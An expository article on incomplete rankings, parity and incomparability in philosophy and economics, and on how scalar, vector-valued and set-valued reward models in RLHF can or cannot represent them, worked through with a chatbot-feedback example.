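# Vector-valued, multi-objective and set-valued rewards as representations of incomplete rankings

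## Incomplete rankings and why a single reward number cannot hold them

A ranking is complete if, for every two options, it puts one above the other or ranks them exactly equal. In an incomplete ranking, there are some pairs where neither option is better and the two are not equal either. Economists and decision theorists have usually assumed complete rankings, while many philosophers doubt that human values provide them. The disagreement matters for machine learning because developers commonly train language models with a learned reward, a number that estimates how good people would find each answer. Scoring each answer with a single number always produces a complete ranking, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Researchers who want to represent incomplete rankings have proposed other kinds of reward, including lists of several numbers, sets of reward functions, and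 probability distributions over reward. Each method has to preserve the incompleteness from people's judgments of the answers through to the system's choice of an action, and can lose it at any stage.

### Better, worse, equal, incomparable

A person who compares two options, x and y, in some respect may rank x above y, rank x below y, be indifferent between them, or find them incomparable. In this field, indifference means that the two are exactly equal, so any small improvement to one would make it better than the other. This differs from the everyday sense of not caring. Two options are incomparable if neither ranks above the other and they are not equal.

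"Incommensurable" is often confused with "incomparable". The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, calls two items incommensurable when no common unit measures both, and incomparable when no positive relation of comparison holds between them. Incommensurable items can still be ranked. Justice and mercy plausibly have no common unit, yet a state's policy of proportional punishment clearly does more for the state's legitimacy than one traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket. Incomparable items are always incommensurable, however, because a common unit would provide a comparison. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies "incommensurable" to any pair in which neither item is better and the two are not equal, and Joseph Raz, whose 1986 discussion started much of the modern debate, treated the two words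 as synonyms. It is safest to keep "incommensurable" for values without a common unit and "incomparable" for options that a ranking leaves unranked.

Things must also be compared in some respect, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Cheese is better than chalk in taste, but it makes no sense to ask whether it is better without naming a respect. When someone rates chatbot answers, the instruction sets the covering consideration. Two answers that are easy to compare for accuracy may be incomparable when the rater is asked only which is better.

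### The small-improvement test

Suppose an aspiring novelist asks a chatbot for an opinion on a manuscript, and a reader scores possible answers for candour and for kindness, each out of ten.

| Answer | Candour | Kindness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| A+ | 6.5 | 2 | 4.25 |

With equal weights, A and B tie at 4, which is consistent with the reader being unable to say which is better. A+ points out one more real flaw than A and is no less kind, and the reader agrees that it improves on A. If A and B were equal, A+ would also have to be better than B, and its average is a quarter of a point higher. But the reader may still have no preference between A+ and B, which would mean that A and B were not equal.

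This is the small-improvement test. Raz called the pattern the mark of incommensurability, and Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), trace the contemporary notion back to it. Raz's example was a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career does not settle the matter. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues from the premises that A is neither better nor worse than B, that A+ is better than A, and that A+ is not better than B. To conclude that A and B are not equal, the argument also needs the principle that equals can replace each other in any comparison. If A and B were equal, B could replace A in "A+ is better than A", and the result, "A+ is better than B", would contradict the third premise.

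Chang's example of lemon sorbet and apple pie answers the worry that the improvement was too slight to notice. Suppose we add whipped cream to the pie. If the gain falls within the taster's margin of error, we add more cream and some cinnamon until the pie definitely tastes better than before. The taster may still not find it tastier than the sorbet. The novelist's reader is in the same position, having noticed the extra candour and approved of it.

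Changing the weights does not help. Suppose candour has weight w, between 0 and 1, and kindness has weight 1 − w. A then scores 2 + 4w, A+ scores 2 + 4.5w and B scores 6 − 4w. A ties with B only at w = 1/2, and A+ ties with B only at w = 8/17 (about 0.47), so no single weighting ties B with both. Nor does any weighting leave a pair unranked.

### What such cases are

The test rules out equality, but what else it shows is disputed. *The small improvement argument* (2008) holds that the test alone is not enough to distinguish incomparability from vagueness in words like "better".

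Raz accepts the result that no comparison holds. On his view, a choice can still be rational. If a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts, simply wanting the pear can make it reasonable to take the pear. Chang objects that the want was either weighed already, so Raz counts it twice, or irrelevant at the start, so bringing it in changes the choice the person faced.

Chang's alternative is parity, a fourth way for two options to compare, besides better, worse and equal. A difference in value can have a size and a direction. It has both when one option is better and neither when the options are equal. When options are on a par, the difference is greater than zero but favours neither. To support this, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Chang argues that Mozart is comparable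 with the last sculptor and that one small step cannot destroy comparability, so Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. This argument relies on a long run of small steps, a pattern of reasoning known to go wrong (losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but losing enough of them does), and it is the weaker part of the case for parity. The distinction between parity and incomparability matters because, for Chang, choosing between incomparable options falls outside reason, while a person can rationally commit to one of several options on a par. Chang has since extended this idea to the design of AI.

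In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), John Broome compares a fixed adventurous career with a secure career at every possible income. The secure career is better at high incomes and worse at low ones, and there is a zone in between with no determinate answer. In that zone, either it is false that either career is better than the other, or it is neither true nor false. Broome argues that the first reading does not allow the zone to have blurred edges. His argument uses what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. If a secure job were in a blur at the upper edge, it would be false that the adventurous career is better than the job, and not false that the job is better. The principle then implies that the job is better, so it is not in a blur. Since the edges do seem blurred, the whole zone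 looks like vagueness.

Broome supports the principle with the case of a Canberra suburb that must be named after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye is greater and not false that Exe is, nobody would hesitate to name it after Exe. Chang replies that such a slight asymmetry settles the comparison only if something like weight underlies it, and that incommensurable values lack this. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) also raises doubts about Broome's argument and offers a formal model that allows both incommensurability and vagueness. The principle has attracted enough counterexamples that the argument is not decisive, but even without the principle, vagueness could still explain why the reader has trouble comparing A and B.

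Epistemicists go further and deny that there is any gap. On their theory, a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. If they are right, the two careers are equal at exactly one income, and anyone who infers from the small-improvement test that no ranking exists is wrong, because the ranking exists but nobody can know it. Chang's sorbet example was meant to block this view as well, since a person seems to have the last word on what tastes better to them right now. An epistemicist can answer that "tastier to me" is as vague as "bald", and I don't see how the example alone could settle that.

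These accounts call for different rewards. If Raz or Chang is right, a faithful reward must be able to represent a fourth verdict. Theorists who favour vagueness often say that "better" has many acceptable precise meanings, each with its own complete ranking, and that a comparison is true only when all of them agree. Economists represent incomplete preferences in the same way, with a set of utility functions. If the epistemicists are right, one complete ranking exists, and a probability distribution over ordinary rewards should represent our uncertainty about it.

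### From human comparisons to a scalar reward

The standard method of training on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes its basic form in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the "policy", so that its answers get higher rewards from the reward model.

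The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into one number, r(x), for an answer x to a given prompt. This is a scalar reward. The link between the number and the human judgements is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a judge prefers x to y:

P(x over y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

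The probability that one answer is chosen over the other depends only on the difference between their rewards. A difference of zero gives a probability of one half, and 2.2 gives about 90%. The training loss for each recorded comparison is −log P(chosen over rejected), so training raises the chosen answer's reward relative to the rejected one's. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that in the ordinary set-up the rater must name a winner and cannot answer "incomparable".

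A single reward number cannot represent this ranking exactly, even with better data. Suppose that some reward r gave x a higher number than y exactly when x is better than y. Neither A nor B is better, so r(A) = r(B). A+ is better than A, so r(A+) > r(A), and hence r(A+) > r(B). That would make A+ better than B, which the reader denies. The argument relies only on the order of the numbers, not their size, so *Incommensurability and Vagueness* concludes that even a purely ordinal scale is unavailable. A scalar reward can still respect every preference the reader has, but only by adding preferences the reader does not have.

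One possible repair is to say that x beats y only when r(x) exceeds r(y) by more than some margin d, and to treat anything closer as no verdict. This can work for three options if A+ is more than d above A and B is midway between them, within d of each. But suppose the reader also considers A++, at (7, 2), prefers it to A+, and still has no preference between it and B. A++ must then be more than 2d above A, so B cannot be within d of both A and A++. Even where the margin works, it gives no verdict both for A against B and for A against an exact copy of A, so it cannot distinguish a missing preference from equality.

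Suppose raters pick A+ over A in 90% of comparisons, because it is visibly the same answer with something added, and split evenly whenever B is one of the pair. In a Bradley-Terry model, the even splits require all three rewards to be equal, but the 90% requires the rewards for A+ and A to differ by 2.2, so no set of rewards satisfies both. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit is roughly 0.58 for A+, 0 for B and −0.58 for A. The fitted model predicts that A+ beats A only 76% of the time, and that A+ beats B and B beats A 64% of the time each. The raters collectively had no preference between B and either version, but the reward model places B strictly between them. Training the policy on this reward, or picking the highest-scoring of several answers, then favours A+ over B.

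Lambert acknowledges that modelling preferences at best compresses a multidimensional reward into one number, and lists preferences that may not be comparable among the ways practice departs from theory. The usual theoretical justification for using a single number is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives a numerical utility from preferences that satisfy certain axioms. One of those axioms is completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared, so the theorem gives no reason to believe that preferences are complete.

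Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve, because every application of machine learning needs a scalar-valued objective function and such a function cannot represent parity. The first premise conflates a training loss, which measures how badly a model fits its data, with a scalar reward, which ranks the options. A model can output two scores for each answer, or a whole distribution, and still learn by minimising one loss. Goodman's argument therefore counts against using a single reward number but does not rule out the alternatives.

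### Three tests for the alternatives

The small-improvement test checks whether a proposal separates incomparability from indifference. A and B must be unranked, A+ must beat A, and A+ must remain unranked against B. An exact copy of A should be equal to A, since otherwise the representation cannot express equality. A big enough improvement to A must also beat B. For example, an answer at (9, 6) is far more candid than B and just as kind, so a method that leaves the two unranked has passed the earlier checks by ranking too few pairs.

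A reward representation should distinguish incomparability from uncertainty. Suppose a reader firmly prefers one of two answers, but a developer with little data thinks it equally likely that A is worth 5 and B is worth 3, or the reverse. Both expected rewards are 4, so a quarter-point improvement to A breaks the tie. More comparisons would also reveal which answer the reader prefers, whereas no number of comparisons would remove a real gap in the reader's ranking. If a rater gives no answer, the developer can't tell from that alone whether the cause is incomparability or uncertainty. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) distinguishes incomparability, where an expert cannot or rationally will not take a definite position, from abstention. It also cites psychological experiments in which people put off a decision more often when the options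 conflicted, and also when they were similarly attractive. Even if the gap is itself a kind of uncertainty, as an epistemicist will say, a developer needs to know whether asking again would help.

**Does the distinction survive until the system acts?** The system has to choose, but choosing A does not mean it ranks A above B. The failure to look for is collapse, which is any step after which incomparable options count as ranked or equal. One test is to offer the system a choice between A and B, then between A+ (a slightly improved A) and B. If it might pick either option both times, the incomparability may have survived. If it stores candour and kindness separately but averages them just before it acts, it will pick A+ over B every time, just as it would have with a scalar reward.

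## How a set of utilities represents an incomplete ranking

Economists who dropped the assumption that any two options can be ranked still used numerical utilities, but gave each option several instead of one. They counted one option as at least as good as another only when it scored at least as high on every utility. The proposals for incomplete rewards use the same mathematics, whether their numbers come from separate objectives, an ensemble of models or a probability distribution.

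### The multi-utility representation

Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y". A utility function u gives each option a number. A set U of utility functions represents a ranking when, for every two options x and y,

x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

Economists call this a multi-utility representation. One option is better than another when its value is at least as high under every utility and higher under at least one. Options x and y are equal when they have the same value under every utility, and incomparable when x is higher under one utility and y is higher under another. An exact copy of answer A has the same value as A under every utility, so this representation distinguishes equality from incomparability, unlike the rule with a margin.

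Any ranking of this form is reflexive (each option is at least as good as itself) and transitive, because ≥ between numbers is both. Mathematicians call such a ranking a preorder. The converse also holds, since every preorder has a multi-utility representation. *Partial Representations of Orderings* (Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon, 2024) credits this result to Özgür Evren and Efe Ok. One construction uses a utility u_z for each option z, which gives x the number 1 if x ≽ z and 0 otherwise. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x ≽ z whenever y ≽ z, so no u_z puts y higher. If x is not at least as good as y, then u_y puts y higher, because it gives 1 to y and 0 to x.

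For the novelist's three answers, the first of these utilities gives 1 to A and A+, the second gives 1 only to B, and the third gives 1 only to A+. A+ beats A because it scores higher on the third utility and ties on the other two. B is incomparable with both because it scores lower than they do on the first utility and higher on the second.

Any reflexive and transitive ranking can be represented by a set of utilities, even if it is incomplete. But utilities that take only the values zero and one just restate the ranking and give no guidance about an answer that nobody has compared. The harder theorems are about better-behaved utilities, such as continuous ones. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, obtains a continuous utility whose value is a list of numbers, for preferences that are "not too incomplete". Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility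 representation of preference relations*, find that sets of continuous or semicontinuous utilities exist under surprisingly weak conditions on the ranking, except when the set has to be finite. Bosi and colleagues report that one theorem in that paper is incorrect, though they rely on the basic existence result.

### From Aumann's single utility to a set

Much of this theory concerns lotteries, such as a fair coin flip between A and B. In 1962 Robert Aumann asked what expected utility theory could still provide without completeness. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) describes his answer as a single utility function u that gives lottery p a higher expected utility than lottery q if p is better, and the same expected utility if they are equally good.

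Both conditions go only from the ranking to the function. The equal-weight averages of candour and kindness satisfy both for the three answers, although the reader makes only one of the comparisons they imply, the one between A+ and A. Someone who had only the averages could not tell which comparisons came from the reader. Evren concludes that a function of this kind extends an incomplete ranking to a complete one without characterising it. The function is still useful because maximising it never selects an option when a better one is available.

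Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the two-way version in 2004. In their theorem, p ≽ q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least that of q for every u in a set U. *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) restates the conditions for finitely many outcomes, where such a set exists if and only if the ranking of lotteries is a preorder that satisfies independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Incomparable lotteries also stay incomparable, so if A and B are incomparable, a coin flip between A and some answer C is incomparable with a coin flip between B and C. Continuity means that a ranking that holds throughout a converging sequence of lotteries also holds at the limit.

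The original theorem also covers some infinite sets of outcomes, under a stronger continuity condition. Leonetti answers a question it left open, about lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes. The representation still holds if the set of outcomes is countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it can fail if the set is uncountable. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* finds a similar boundary between countable and uncountable dimension. Rankings of chatbot answers fall on the countable side, because finite texts can be numbered. Leonetti also studies rankings that satisfy reflexivity and independence but need not be transitive or continuous. Representing such a ranking takes a family of sets of utilities, with p ≽ q when each set contains at least one utility whose expected value is at least as high for p as for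 q.

The set in the 2004 theorem may contain a utility that ties two lotteries even though one is better. For instance, a utility that counts only kindness ties A+ with A, so a system that maximised it could pick A even when A+ is available. Evren proves a theorem in which every utility in the set has Aumann's two properties. The theorem requires that if p is better than q, then every lottery close enough to p is also better than q, and p is also better than every lottery close enough to q.

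### How far the set is unique

An ordinary expected utility function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, but sets of utilities that represent the same ranking can differ in more ways. A set U can be expanded to include all positive multiples of its members, these utilities plus any constant, and all weighted averages and limits of the results. This produces a closed convex cone that represents the same ranking as U, because if every utility in U gives p at least as high an expected value as q, so does every utility in the cone. By the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, two sets represent the same ranking of lotteries exactly when they generate the same cone.

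Suppose the set consists of weighted sums of the two scores, with a weight on candour anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Every sum in the range is a weighted average of the two at its ends, so those two utilities alone give the same ranking as the whole set. Adding fifty more weightings just below 0.6 would greatly raise the share of utilities that put A above B without changing the ranking. The share of utilities that favour an option therefore has no meaning in this representation. A method that treats 80% agreement as a stronger preference than 60% uses extra information, such as a probability for each utility.

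This uniqueness requires a ranking of every lottery, which no data set contains. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) describes the admissible utilities for finitely many options without lotteries. Each recorded preference becomes a linear inequality, and the utilities that satisfy all the inequalities form a cone with flat sides. The reader's ranking of the three answers gives only one inequality, u(A+) ≥ u(A), so B can have any utility. Weights from 0.1 to 0.9 would also reproduce this ranking, so more comparisons are needed to narrow the range.

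### Why a list of scores is not enough

The rule for comparing two lists of scores determines whether a ranking is incomplete. Storing candour and kindness separately is not enough, because the same lists can give very different rankings under different rules.

A weighted sum turns each list into one number and so ranks every pair. Lexical priority also ranks every pair, comparing candour first and using kindness only to break ties. But when the scores can be any real numbers, no utility function can represent it, as Candeal (2024) notes in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*. Each level of candour would need its own interval of the number line to order the levels of kindness, and the line cannot hold that many separate intervals. A ranking can therefore be complete even though no single utility function represents it. If the scores come in half-points up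 to ten, however, 100 times candour plus kindness works. Lexical priority also violates continuity, and Aryal shows that requiring continuous utilities shrinks the admissible set to a single direction.

Pareto dominance ranks one answer above another only if the first is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Applying the unanimity rule to weights from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a fourth ranking. We can see how it differs from Pareto dominance by extending the candour scale to twenty and adding an answer D at (20, 1), which explains the manuscript's faults to the novelist page by page and is slightly less kind than A.

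| Pair | Equal weights | Candour first | Pareto dominance | Weights 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | A+ | A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A and B | equal | A | incomparable | incomparable |
| A+ and B | A+ | A+ | incomparable | incomparable |
| D and B | D | D | incomparable | D |

At a weight of 0.4 on candour, A scores 3.6, A+ scores 3.8 and B scores 4.4. At 0.6 the scores are 4.4, 4.7 and 3.6. B therefore ranks above both A and A+ at 0.4 and below both at 0.6. D scores 8.6 at one end of this range and 12.4 at the other, so it beats B at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

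Pareto dominance leaves D and B unranked because D is less kind. It would do the same for an answer at (20, 5.9), which is eighteen points more candid than B and only a tenth of a point less kind. No gain in candour makes up for any loss of kindness, so Pareto dominance can leave far too many pairs unranked. It is equivalent to letting the weight on candour range from 0 to 1. With the narrower range, one point of kindness is worth at least two-thirds of a point of candour and at most one and a half. A is four points less kind than B, so six more points of candour than B are enough to make up the difference, and an improved A beats B once its candour reaches 8.

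The value judgment is therefore in the set of weights, and measuring candour and kindness more accurately would not supply it. *Value Relations* (Rabinowicz 2008) makes a related point about cars that differ in speed and comfort. If each ordering in the set reflected one aspect, and "better" required all the orderings to agree, a gain in one aspect could never make up for a loss in another. So each utility has to represent an overall judgment, made after weighing the aspects.

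A score can also be a set. Munari (2020), in *Multi-utility representations of incomplete preferences induced by set-valued risk measures*, scores a financial position by the set of capital additions that would make it acceptable. One position ranks at least as high as another if every addition that makes the second acceptable also makes the first acceptable. This ranking is complete when the additions are in a single currency, but usually incomplete when they can be in two. For example, an empty account needs nothing in either currency, while an account that holds one euro and owes one dollar needs a dollar but can spare a euro, so neither set of additions contains the other. Munari proves that a family of ordinary utilities, one for each way of pricing the additions, gives exactly the same ranking.

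### How many utilities a ranking needs

The order dimension of a partial order (a preorder in which no two distinct options are ranked equal) is the smallest number of complete orders whose shared preferences are exactly those of the partial order. Candeal proves that when the set of options is countable, a finite set of utilities can represent the partial order if and only if this dimension is finite. The dimension is then the smallest number of scores needed to reproduce the ranking by Pareto dominance.

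Some incomplete rankings need more than two utilities. Suppose answers can have three virtues, candour, kindness and brevity. Three answers have one virtue each, and three have two each. Each answer with two virtues ranks above the two answers that have just one of those virtues, and no other pair is ranked. The merely candid answer is incomparable with the kind and brief one, so some utility must score the merely candid answer higher. For the same reason, some utility must score the merely kind answer above the candid and brief one. These can't be the same utility, because every utility must score the kind and brief answer at least as high as the merely kind one, and the candid and brief answer at least as high as the merely candid one. A utility that met all four conditions would score the merely candid answer higher than itself. The same argument applies to the merely brief answer, so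 each of the three single-virtue answers needs a different utility.

Rabinowicz and Candeal both use a six-option order with this structure. If there are n virtues, and the answers have either one of them or all but one, the ranking needs n utilities. Candeal extends the pattern to infinitely many options, which an infinite list of utilities can represent but a finite list cannot. Weighted sums of two scores cannot produce a ranking of dimension three, because any range of weights has only two ends.

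Finding the smallest set is hard because the disagreements interact. For each incomparable pair x and y, one utility must put x higher and another must put y higher. A program has to distribute these requirements among as few utilities as possible, and no utility's requirements can form a cycle with the known preferences. The number of possible distributions grows exponentially with the number of pairs. Checking whether two utilities are enough is quick, but Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that checking whether three are enough is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Only the search for a minimum is hard, since the construction from zeros and ones immediately gives a set with one utility per option.

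Keeping only the range of each option's scores can change the ranking, because the ranges omit which weight produced which score. Across weights from 0.4 to 0.6, A and B both range from 3.6 to 4.4, but A scores highest exactly where B scores lowest. A+ ranges from 3.8 to 4.7. If an option's whole range must lie above another's to beat it, A+ no longer beats A. If it is enough for both ends of the range to be higher, A+ beats B, and the two are no longer incomparable.

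No choice of ranges makes the stricter rule work. The philosopher Joshua Gert had proposed it for permissible strengths of preference, and Rabinowicz refutes it with a fourth option, B+, a slightly kinder version of B that the reader still cannot rank against A. The rule requires the range for A+ to lie wholly above that for A, and the range for B+ wholly above that for B. If the top of A's range is at least as high as the top of B's, A+ lies wholly above B. If it is lower, B+ lies wholly above A. Either way, the rule implies a preference that the reader does not have. The looser rule can work with specially chosen ranges, but only for rankings of dimension one or two.

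### What the set leaves open

The representation theorems allow more than one interpretation of the utilities in the set. In Leonetti's examples, they could represent the tastes of a person who is unsure what they will like in the future, or the complete rankings held by the members of a group. On Broome's view that such cases are vague, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 would be one acceptable precise meaning of "better", and "A is better than B" would be neither true nor false.

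Rabinowicz offers another reading, in which the set contains the preferences that a rational person may have. One option is better than another if rationality requires preferring it, and the two are equal if rationality requires indifference. Because preferring B to A is permissible, "A is better than B" is false. If a system reported "neither answer is better", the report would be correct on this reading but too strong on Broome's.

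Chang had proposed a similar model with a class of legitimate evaluations. Rabinowicz objects that if two options are on a par, an evaluation that puts one above the other is incorrect, so it is hard to see how it could be legitimate. This objection doesn't apply to preferences if they are dispositions to choose, because a person can be disposed to choose one option without judging it better.

However, a set of complete utilities cannot separate parity from incomparability. Each utility either ranks A and B or ties them, so the set cannot represent someone who rightly has no attitude to the pair. Rabinowicz therefore allows the permissible orderings to have gaps. In a gap, a person sees reasons on both sides and has not resolved them. They will choose if forced, but they are not disposed to choose either option. Two options are on a par if some permissible ordering ranks the first higher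 and another ranks the second higher. They are incomparable if every permissible ordering has a gap between them. The four possible attitudes to a pair are preference either way, indifference and a gap. At least one must be permissible, so there are fifteen possible relations between two options.

This distinction would complicate the reward, because no utility function can represent an ordering with gaps. Each permissible ordering would need its own set of utilities, so a reward built on this model would be a set of sets. Developers would also have to find out from raters whether a preference is merely optional or inappropriate. Rabinowicz is unsure whether rationality ever requires a gap between two options when a covering consideration applies to both. He suggests that the most likely cases are tragic dilemmas, such as Sophie's choice between her children. For most chatbot answers, a preference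 either way seems permissible, so a single set of utilities would lose little. In *Value relations revisited* (2012), Rabinowicz acknowledges several objections to the 2008 model and tries to answer them by reinterpreting its notion of preference.

The cone also cannot show whether indifference between A and B is permissible when preferring either one is. If one utility puts A higher and another puts B higher, some weighted average of the two ties them, and adding that average never changes the ranking. The philosopher David Braddon-Mitchell suggested to Rabinowicz a case where indifference might be impermissible. One may prefer analytic philosophy to continental philosophy, or the reverse, but indifference between them seems irrational.

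A set of weights also has sharp boundaries. An improved A at (8, 2) ties with B at a weight of 0.4 and scores higher at every weight above that. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's rule counts this A as better than B. Evren's rule leaves the two incomparable because it requires every utility to put A strictly higher. Rabinowicz would call A at least as good as B but neither better nor equal, and Chang's model would put the two on a par. At (7.9, 2), A scores lower than B at 0.4, and none of the four counts it as better.

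A tenth of a point seems too small to make such a difference, and it seems implausible that a weight of 0.4 is acceptable but 0.399 is not. If the edges of incomparability are blurred, as Broome holds, an exact range misrepresents them. A defender can reply that "acceptable" is vague too, and use several ranges, one inside another. Giving each weight a probability would blur the edges more smoothly, but ranking answers by their average score would then make the ranking complete again. A single weight of 0.5 is no less arbitrary than a range, and it gives a verdict on every pair. Still, a range that is too wide can only remove verdicts that the reader holds, and one that is too narrow can only add verdicts that the reader does not hold.

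## What comparison data record and what they lose

A set of utilities can represent an incomplete ranking, but a developer still has to learn that set from people's judgments. Raters usually compare two answers at a time, and the options on the form determine whether the data can record a missing preference.

### How an unranked pair enters the data

Suppose the novelist's reader has to compare A with B and has no preference. If the form requires a winner, the reader picks one and the record shows a preference. Other forms let the reader mark a tie or skip the pair. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues, in early work on training neural networks from human comparisons, counted a tie as half a win for each side and discarded pairs the rater could not compare. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, by Simone Drago, Marco Mussi, Leonardo Bianconi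 and Alberto Maria Metelli, describes discarding as the most common treatment of incomparable pairs.

Discarding the comparisons with B leaves only the reader's preference for A+ over A. Any reward for B fits that record, but a scalar reward model must still give B a number, which ranks it against A and A+. B's rank then depends on how the model generalises from other answers, not on what the reader thinks of B.

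Recording ties doesn't help, because a scalar model still puts B between A and A+, as it does with evenly split choices. Statisticians have given ties their own probability since the 1960s. In Rao and Kupper's model (1967), a judge reports a tie when the difference in utility is too small to perceive. Davidson's model (1970) makes ties most likely when the options are equally good. Both models place the options on a single scale, where a tie can only mean that two options are close together. Neither can represent a tie between two very different answers, one much more candid and the other much kinder.

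### Why forced choices look like noise

Forced choice hides incomparability more thoroughly, because the record contains only ordinary preferences. A lemma by Benavoli and colleagues describes such a record. Suppose a rater cares about candour and kindness and would rather leave A and B unranked, but has to pick one. The rater settles on some weight for candour and picks whichever has the higher weighted total. Nothing fixes the weight, so it varies from one comparison to the next. The lemma models it as a random draw from a Beta distribution, which is confined to values between 0 and 1.

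Let Δ₁ be the lead of x over y in candour and Δ₂ its lead in kindness, which is negative if x is less kind. With weight w on candour, the overall lead of x is wΔ₁ + (1 − w)Δ₂. If w has mean t and standard deviation τ, this lead has mean tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂ and standard deviation τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|. When the weights cluster closely around t, a normal bell curve approximates their distribution well, which gives

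P(x over y) ≈ Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A common model of a rater with one utility and unreliable judgement has the same form, with the difference in utility on top and the amount of noise underneath. A fully rational rater with two utilities therefore looks like an error-prone rater with one.

With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, about two-thirds of the weights fall between 0.4 and 0.6. A+ leads B by 4.5 in candour and trails by 4 in kindness. Its mean lead is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.1 × 8.5 = 0.85, and Φ(0.25/0.85) is about 0.62. The reader therefore picks A+ over B in 62% of comparisons, those where the weight on candour exceeds 8/17. The reader picks A over B in half of comparisons, and A+ over A in all of them, because A+ wins at every positive weight.

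A Bradley-Terry model fitted only to the comparisons of A+ with B would turn the 62% into a reward gap of 0.47, a weak preference that the reader does not have. The error grows when the model is fitted to all three pairs together. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting rewards are roughly 1.2 for A+, 0 for B and −0.6 for A. The model then predicts that A+ beats B 76% of the time and B beats A 65% of the time. Because the reader firmly prefers A+ to A, the fit pushes their rewards apart and ranks B clearly between them.

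Forced choices still preserve some trace of the incomparability. A+ has the same average lead, a quarter of a point, over both A and B, so a rater with one utility and constant noise would pick A+ equally often against each. This reader picks A+ every time against A but only 62% of the time against B, because the noise in the formula is 17 times larger when the two scores conflict. A learner that accounted for this change in noise could in principle detect the two utilities from forced choices alone. It would need many comparisons of the same or similar pairs by the same person, since a group of raters who each weighted the two scores in their own fixed way could also produce a 62–38 split.

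The exact formula depends on the Beta distribution and on having two utilities. Benavoli and colleagues note that other ways of resolving the conflict also make a rational person look unreliable, and conclude that an alignment procedure built on forced choices is flawed from the start. That conclusion is too strong for pairs that the rater can rank. D, the very candid answer at (20, 1), beats B at every weight above 5/23, so the reader would pick D more than 99% of the time and the recorded ranking would be right.

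### Do people avoid choosing when values conflict?

If people have gaps in their rankings, they might choose differently when a form lets them decline. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir tested a related idea in *Choice under Conflict* (1992). They asked people to imagine that they were thinking of buying a CD player and passed a shop with a one-day sale. When the shop offered only a popular Sony for $99, 34% said they would wait. The share was 46% when the shop also offered a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169, and 24% when the second player was instead an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105.

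If someone gives every option a value, including waiting, and takes the highest, adding a player to the shop should never make them more likely to wait. Adding one might have that effect on a person with an incomplete ranking. Buying the Sony was better than waiting when it was the only player, but once the better Aiwa was also available, there was no longer a single best purchase. The inferior Aiwa caused no such conflict, and it gave people a reason to feel that the Sony was a good buy. In 1995, Redelmeier and Shafir reported a similar pattern among doctors, some of whom would have prescribed a drug if it were the only one available but prescribed neither when there were two.

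Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (2022) reports 40 direct and conceptual replications with 26,703 participants, which cast doubt on whether conflict between options reliably makes people defer. People also defer for other reasons. Dhar (1997) contrasts consumers who wait because they hope to find something better with consumers who avoid a difficult trade-off. In the seven experiments of *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, people put off important decisions more often than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost them money and whether or not the options conflicted. However, importance made no difference when one option was clearly dominant.

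Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency*, studied a situation closer to the rater's by comparing people who had to choose with people who could defer. According to Drago and colleagues, those who could defer made more consistent choices, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their choices and deferrals together better than the standard model of rational choice did. The forced-choice lemma would predict the first finding, but a rater with a single noisy utility would also look more consistent when able to defer, because deferring removes the hardest pairs, which are nearly equal in utility. The second finding is better evidence for incomplete preferences because it uses the deferrals as data.

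None of this shows that a skipped comparison means incomparability, since the rater may want more time for an important question. The failure to replicate also doesn't show that people's rankings are complete, because a person can lack a preference and still pick something without delay, as the forced-choice lemma assumes. So a developer who wants to know about incomparability has to ask raters about it more directly.

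### Learning from an explicit "incomparable" answer

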